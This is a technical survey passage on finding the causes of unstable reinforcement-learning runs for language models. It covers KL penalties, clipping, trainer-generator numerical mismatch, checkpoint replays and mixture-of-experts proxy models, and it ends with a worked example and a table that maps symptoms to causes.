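Teams that dropped the KL penalty kept other restraints. DAPO and Magistral still clip, and MiniMax-M1 caps the importance ratio. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) removed both the ratio and the clip on Countdown, following a method whose developers had reported success without them. Both runs collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps, but a strong KL penalty stabilised training. In another test, where every update used fresh samples, a KL penalty did not help and the reward fell to zero around step 900, though only one coefficient was tried.

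In Lian's experiments, accuracy was highest at a $\beta$ of 0.0075 or 0.01 and much lower at 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. Correcting the penalty's gradient may matter less in some runs than the theory suggests. Pan reports that a developer of NVIDIA's NeMo RL implemented Tang and Munos's correction in June 2025 and withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, NeMo RL began using the corrected gradient for every run with a KL penalty.

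Teams also differ on whether to apply limits to *single tokens or whole responses*. The MiniMax models limit each token's ratio separately, while a 2026 LongCat model uses GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole response. FlashREINFORCE reports a controlled test of a related choice, whether to exclude individual tokens or whole responses that are too far from the current policy. The run that excluded whole responses stayed stable through 2,160 steps and scored 53.1 on AMC23, a set of math competition problems. The run that excluded tokens reached 51.9 but collapsed by step 1,237, so a shorter experiment could have missed the difference. Its score fell to 26.3 and its entropy rose from 0.37 to 5.6.

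A constant *entropy bonus* has little support in these reports. It failed in Verma's runs and lowered accuracy in Lian's 520-step PPO runs. Bonuses that adapt to a target gave better results, as in Jin and colleagues' comparison. The reports also differ on whether entropy should rise or fall. DAPO found that a slow rise helped performance, while Verma's scores improved during a slow fall.

*Dynamic sampling* gave DAPO its largest gain, but Lian got better accuracy without it, and it added over 25% to the time per step. Lian suggests that the filter removes correct responses and leaves only inferior ones to compare. This explanation does not fit DAPO's version, which discards whole groups. Lian's result may reflect a different implementation, the small model or the simple task.

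### Few seeds, similar models and missing failures

Most of these comparisons use one training run per setting. DAPO, the CISPO test, Lian and at least some of FlashREINFORCE's ablations all use Qwen2.5 models, mostly on mathematics or arithmetic puzzles, so a fix that works in these tests may depend on behaviors Qwen2.5 learned in pretraining. In Pan's sample of 2025 methods that no framework had adopted, only about 10% of the papers trained a policy with at least 30 billion parameters. Small evaluations also add noise. One of Verma's rankings was based on 36 samples and changed when he expanded the test to 500.

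Failed runs seldom become public. Pan screened 7,075 discussion threads from the seven frameworks and found 48 that reported a training failure. Users named no cause in 23 of these and a mismatch between trainer and generator in 12. None named entropy collapse, although 87 of the method papers in Pan's collection address it. This does not show that the problem is rare, because users may not recognise or report it. The technical reports mostly describe runs that ended in a released model, so nobody outside a team can tell how often a recommended fix was in place when training failed.

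## How is the cause of a failing run isolated?

A falling reward curve can have many causes, and changing several settings at once before restarting makes them harder to separate. walkinglabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide* recommends checking the data and environment first, then the evaluation, then the reward, and finally the algorithm. An error in a component checked earlier can look like an error in one checked later. For example, a reward with the wrong sign can raise KL and lower entropy even if the algorithm works correctly.

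### Checks before the first update

Several numbers have known values before the first update. vLLM's *Debugging*, a documentation page for the training library vime, starts with reading the generated text. If the text is garbled, the generator may have the wrong weights, because a checkpoint didn't load or the program assigned parameters to the wrong layers.

Before the first update, the KL to the reference should be exactly zero, because the policy and the reference are still the same model. A nonzero value means that their weights or inputs differ, or that the kernels give different results for identical inputs. The average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ per token is also worth checking. vLLM attributes extremely large values to a configuration error. A value of 0.8 for an instruction-tuned model may mean that the prompts don't follow the format the model learned.

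The probability ratio should be 1. This check covers only the trainer if the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, but covers both the trainer and the generator if the generator supplies them. NVIDIA's *Add New Models* recommends comparing the two programs before training by measuring the average factor by which their token probabilities differ. A value of 1.0 is a perfect match, and anything above 1.05 needs investigation.

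All these checks can pass even if the generator never receives new weights. Repeating the comparison after one deliberately large update catches this fault, because the gap should return to its original size once the generator has the new weights.

*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) shows why these checks should come before any change to the algorithm. After a major generator upgrade in a training system called PipelineRL, the clip fraction, KL, entropy and reward all diverged from an earlier run. The new generator was reporting probabilities from before temperature scaling and token filtering, but the team at first suspected the training objective. Correcting the probabilities brought the mean ratio back to 1, but the clip fraction was still wrong. The reward matched the earlier run only after the team also restored the old caching and scheduling behaviour, changed how the generator received new weights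 and computed the output layer in FP32. The post doesn't measure how much each of these later changes contributed.

### Two short training runs

The next test is to train on a reward that any working system can maximise, such as negative response length. If the reward improves, sampling, scoring, the sign of the advantage and the weight transfer all work at least roughly. If it doesn't, the difficulty of the real task cannot be the reason.

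Phantom clipping had stalled Hugging Face's run on this reward, but the run succeeded once the generator used FP32 like the trainer. However, a trivial reward of this kind teaches the policy to write short responses, so the test may miss errors that build up over thousands of tokens.

To test longer responses, practitioners can train on a small set of problems that the model already solves some of the time. Qi and colleagues allowed success rates of 20% to 80%. At those rates, at most 17% of groups of eight responses all receive the same reward, so a lack of signal can't explain an early failure. If a run fails on this set, the problem is in the algorithm, its settings or the numerics. If it succeeds on this set but fails on the full dataset, the problem is more likely the difficulty of the prompts or the reward, though some faults only appear in longer runs.

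For PPO, walkinglabs recommends an additional test, which is to freeze the policy and train only the value function on a fixed batch of rollouts. If the value function cannot fit even those returns, there is no point in adjusting the policy's settings.

### Reading samples and dating the onset

If a run passes these tests and fails later, the next step is to compare responses to the same prompts from checkpoints before and after the decline. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes sudden drops in reward and lasting KL spikes in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's responses had fragments of control tokens, which mark tool calls and the ends of turns, inside ordinary sentences. From the curves alone, a practitioner could have concluded that the model had lost its ability to do the task. Supervised training on tool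 use before RL smoothed this model's curves, which supports the diagnosis, but a second model still collapsed occasionally after the same training.

Samples can also reveal a problem before the reward does. *ProofVerifier* (2026), on models that check mathematical proofs, reports that the reasoning often became visibly odd just before a collapse, though the final verdict could still be correct. It therefore helps to read the reasoning as well as the answers.

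Practitioners can find which signal changed first by noting the step at which each one left its earlier range and stayed outside it. They need the raw values because smoothing shifts when a change appears to start. For example, a centred average over 25 steps starts to fall 12 steps before a sudden drop. Measuring held-out accuracy every 50 steps locates a change only to within 50 steps.

### Why the first signal is not proof

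A signal that changes before the reward does is a good candidate for a cause, but something that nobody logged may have changed both, or the signal may be less noisy than the reward, so that its change shows sooner. The signal may also have changed by chance. If each of 20 independent signals has a 5% chance of leaving its normal range in a given period, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

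The order in which metrics change also differs between failures. According to walkinglabs, policy collapse usually appears in KL, clip fraction and entropy before it appears in reward. In the flat-KL run from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the reward fell first and the gradient norm spiked later.

In the learning-rate study by Zhang and colleagues, a second run with a lower learning rate kept the trainer–generator gap small, which showed that the gap was at least partly a result of how training was going. The first run's curves could not have shown this, because the gap and the collapse began together, which could mean that the gap caused the collapse.

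In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately disturbed training runs, for example by briefly and sharply raising the learning rate. Before a collapse, several signals drifted together, and no single one was a reliable warning. The researchers found this pattern by looking back from known collapses and do not claim it can predict one.

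### Replaying from a checkpoint

Training curves can suggest why a run failed, and replaying the run can test that explanation. The practitioner returns to a checkpoint from before the instability began and restores the weights, optimiser state, reference model and position in the data. The first replay keeps everything the same. If the run fails again at about the same point, later replays can each change one factor. If it doesn't, the failure may depend on chance or on something the checkpoint did not store.

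| Change | What it tests | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | staleness within a batch | also reduces the total number of updates |
| Lower learning rate | updates that are too large | delays many unrelated failures |
| Matched numerics | trainer–generator mismatch | may require slower kernels |
| Different reward | exploitation or scoring errors | changes what the policy learns |
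| Different seed | chance | needs several runs |

Lowering the learning rate is the least specific of these tests, because it slows nearly everything. Comparing runs at the same reward, as well as at the same step, helps show whether a change fixed the failure or only delayed it. A change that works may still not identify the cause. For example, a higher learning rate rescued Hugging Face's run without removing the difference in number formats.

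Matching the numerics is more specific. Besides VeXact, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a bitwise-matched setup, built on the training library TorchTitan.

Changes that make no difference can also help rule out a cause. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that validation accuracy in mathematics rose briefly and then crashed in RL runs from certain starting checkpoints. Cutting the share of truncated responses from 5% to 1% hardly changed the speed of the collapse. Raising the number of updates per batch from one to four made no visible difference either. The original run already used one, so staleness within a batch could not have caused its failure. A checkpoint from a different kind of earlier training kept its ability during RL, which points to the starting model. The paper suggests that the failing checkpoints had too little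 variety left to explore, but this is less certain.

Zhang and colleagues also ruled out repeated problems as the cause by changing only the amount of data. Their run on about 13,000 problems collapsed after roughly 1.5 passes through the dataset. If repetition had been the cause, a run on a quarter of the data should have collapsed much sooner. Instead, it collapsed more slowly, and a run on 2.5% of the data was still improving at step 300, after about 59 passes.

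Testing one factor at a time can miss a cause when a run has several faults. In PipelineRL, correcting the reported probabilities fixed a real error but left most of the symptoms in place. Keeping each verified correction while testing the next is safer. Once the run works, practitioners can put the faults back one at a time to see which matter.

Replaying saved rollouts helps isolate errors in the trainer. vLLM's documentation describes options for storing every batch and training on it again without a generator. This removes the randomness of sampling, so any change in the gradient must come from the trainer. However, the policy no longer generates its own training data during replay, so replay cannot reproduce a failure that depends on that feedback loop.

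### Seeds as a control

Lee and colleagues ran the same configuration twice without a length penalty, and one run collapsed while the other stayed stable. If a configuration collapses half the time, a useless fix will appear to work in half of all single tests. The chance that five replays with that fix all stay stable is about 3%. The unchanged configuration also needs five replays to estimate how often it collapses.

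Fixing the seed does not guarantee an identical replay, because small numerical differences in the generator can change one token and therefore the rest of the response.

### Reproducing failures in smaller models

Replays of very large models are expensive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis in LLM RL*, propose running them on a *proxy*, a copy of a mixture-of-experts model with most of its experts removed. The team, from Nanjing University and Huawei, builds a proxy in four steps:

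1. Run the original model on a set of sample texts and record which experts it uses for each token.
2. Measure how similar each pair of experts in a layer is, by comparing their router weights, how often the router picks them for the same token, and the internal states they receive.
3. Group similar experts into as many clusters as the proxy should have experts.
4. Keep the most frequently used expert in each cluster, along with its router weights, and delete the rest.

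The rest of the model stays the same, and there is no further training before RL. The table compares two models with their proxies, with accuracy measured on GSM8K before RL.

| Model | Experts per layer | Accelerators | Time per step | Accelerator-hours per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 16 | 129 s | 0.573 | 93.5% |
| Its proxy | 48 | 8 | 115 s | 0.255 | 48.0% |
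| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 256 | 512 | 50 min | 426.7 | 95.0% |
| Its proxy | 16 | 64 | 12 min | 12.8 | 58.5% |

A 300-step replay of DeepSeek-V3.2 would take more than ten days on 512 accelerators. The proxy would take two and a half days on 64, which is one thirty-third of the accelerator time.

Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced two faults into both the Qwen model and its proxy. The first lowered the precision of a scaling factor that the generator uses to compute log-probabilities, which shifted the trainer–generator gap and raised KL in both models. The second switched off policy updates, and the reward largely stopped improving in both. The second result is weak evidence for the method, because almost any model would stop improving if its weights could not change.

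The precision fault is a better test, but a simpler proxy that kept only the most frequently used experts also reproduced the fault. The more elaborate selection of experts mainly preserved more accuracy. A proxy made by merging the experts' weights could not train stably.

The team knew both faults in advance, so these experiments do not show that a proxy can reveal an unknown cause. The team also counted a fault as reproduced if the same signals moved in the same direction with a similar trend, even if the size of the change differed. A proxy therefore can't show whether a numerical gap is large enough to ruin the full model, or when it would do so.

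The proxy's lower accuracy could also hide a failure caused by uniform groups, in which the answers are all correct or all wrong. If every problem had the average success rate, 58% of groups of eight would be uniform in the original Qwen model, compared with less than 1% in its proxy. Routing faults may also be rarer in the proxy, because the router chooses among fewer experts and near-ties are less likely, but the team did not test a routing fault. A proxy is most useful for ruling out causes with little compute, using a healthy proxy run as a control, before confirming the result on the full model.

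### A worked diagnosis

This example and its numbers are invented. A team trains a model on mathematics with GRPO, using 64 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt, four updates per batch and a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. The old probabilities come from the generator. The mean reward has reached 0.60 by step 300, when a hardware failure stops the job. After a restart, the reward falls to 0.45 by step 400. KL divergence from the reference model stays at 0.02 nats per token and entropy at 0.30. But clipping now removes the gradients of 9% of tokens before the first update on each batch, compared with 0.5% before the restart.

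The drop is too large to be sampling noise. Even if all eight responses to a prompt always received the same reward, an average over 20 batches would have a standard deviation of only about 0.014. The team then rescores saved responses from step 290, and the rewards are the same as before, so the scorer has not changed. On a fixed set of prompts, the step-290 checkpoint scores 0.60 and the step-400 checkpoint scores 0.46, which rules out harder prompts as the cause.

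The clipping appears before the first update on a batch, so neither the learning rate nor the number of updates can have caused it. The generator may have outdated weights or report the wrong probabilities, or the generator and trainer may compute probabilities differently. The logs show that the weights are current. Comparing the settings from before and after the restart shows that the generator is now a newer version and the trainer uses FP32 arithmetic instead of BF16.

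vLLM's *v1 guide* gives a reason to suspect the generator, because newer versions report probabilities from before temperature scaling by default. But that error would shift the mean ratio. Suppose two tokens have unscaled probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the generator samples at a temperature of 0.7. The trainer, which applies the temperature, gives them 87.9% and 12.1%. The mean ratio over the sampled tokens is then

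$$0.879\times\frac{0.879}{0.8}+0.121\times\frac{0.121}{0.2}\approx1.04.$$

The team measures 1.00, as expected if the generator reports the probabilities it actually used. When the team scores a saved batch again with BF16 arithmetic in the trainer, the share of clipped tokens falls from 9% to 0.4%. This explains the clipping, but not yet the fall in reward. The team therefore replays the run from step 290 with three seeds for each change:

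| Replay with the restarted job's settings | Mean reward at step 400 |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.44, 0.45, 0.47 |
| Old generator version | 0.44, 0.46, 0.46 |
| One update per batch | 0.45, 0.46, 0.48 |
| Learning rate divided by 10 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.58 |
| BF16 arithmetic in the trainer | 0.61, 0.63, 0.64 |

Only BF16 arithmetic lets the reward rise again. If it had no effect, all three of its runs would still beat the three unchanged runs by chance one time in 20. The lower learning rate reduces the damage but does not remove the cause, since 9% of tokens still lose their gradients before the first update. The cause is phantom clipping, which results from the difference in number formats. Average KL and entropy stay steady because the resulting errors in each update are small and affect only some tokens.

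Other readings would have led elsewhere:

- If clipping had been zero at first and had risen during the later updates on each batch, the team would have suspected the learning rate or the number of updates.
- If the mean ratio had been 1.04, the probabilities reported by the generator would have been the main suspect.
- If the saved responses had scored 0.45 instead of 0.60, the scorer would have changed.
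- If entropy had fallen from 0.30 to 0.02, the team would have checked for a loss of variety and counted the uniform groups.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom pattern | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| KL to the reference is not zero at step one | different weights; inconsistent kernels | score one batch twice with the same model; only inconsistent kernels give different results |
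| Clipping before the first update, mean ratio far from 1 | probabilities from before temperature scaling or filtering; misaligned tokens | sample at temperature 1 without filters; misalignment remains |
| Clipping before the first update, mean ratio near 1 | different numerics; outdated generator weights | transfer the weights again and sample a new batch; a numerical gap remains |
| Even a trivial reward does not improve | failed weight transfer; blocked gradients or wrong sign | compare the generator's probabilities before and after a large update |
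| Reward is flat, but solvable problems work | prompts too hard; prompts too easy | check whether uniform groups are mostly wrong or mostly right |
| Training reward rises, held-out accuracy falls | exploited scorer; memorised prompts | apply an independent scorer to the training prompts; memorised answers still score well |
| Reward falls, responses look as good as before | changed scorer; harder prompts | score old responses again, then run the old checkpoint on the new prompts |
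| KL accelerates, clipping rises within each batch | learning rate too high; too many updates per batch | replay with one update per batch at the same learning rate |
| KL accelerates despite a penalty, little clipping | weak penalty; wrong penalty gradient | train with zero task reward; a correct penalty lowers KL |
| Entropy and reward spread both fall | mastered prompts; lost variety | sample many responses to unsolved prompts; near-identical wrong answers show lost variety |
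| More responses reach the length limit | repetition; problems that need more space | measure repetition, then raise the limit |
| Explained variance stays below zero in PPO | value function cannot learn; policy changes too fast | train only the value function on fixed rollouts |
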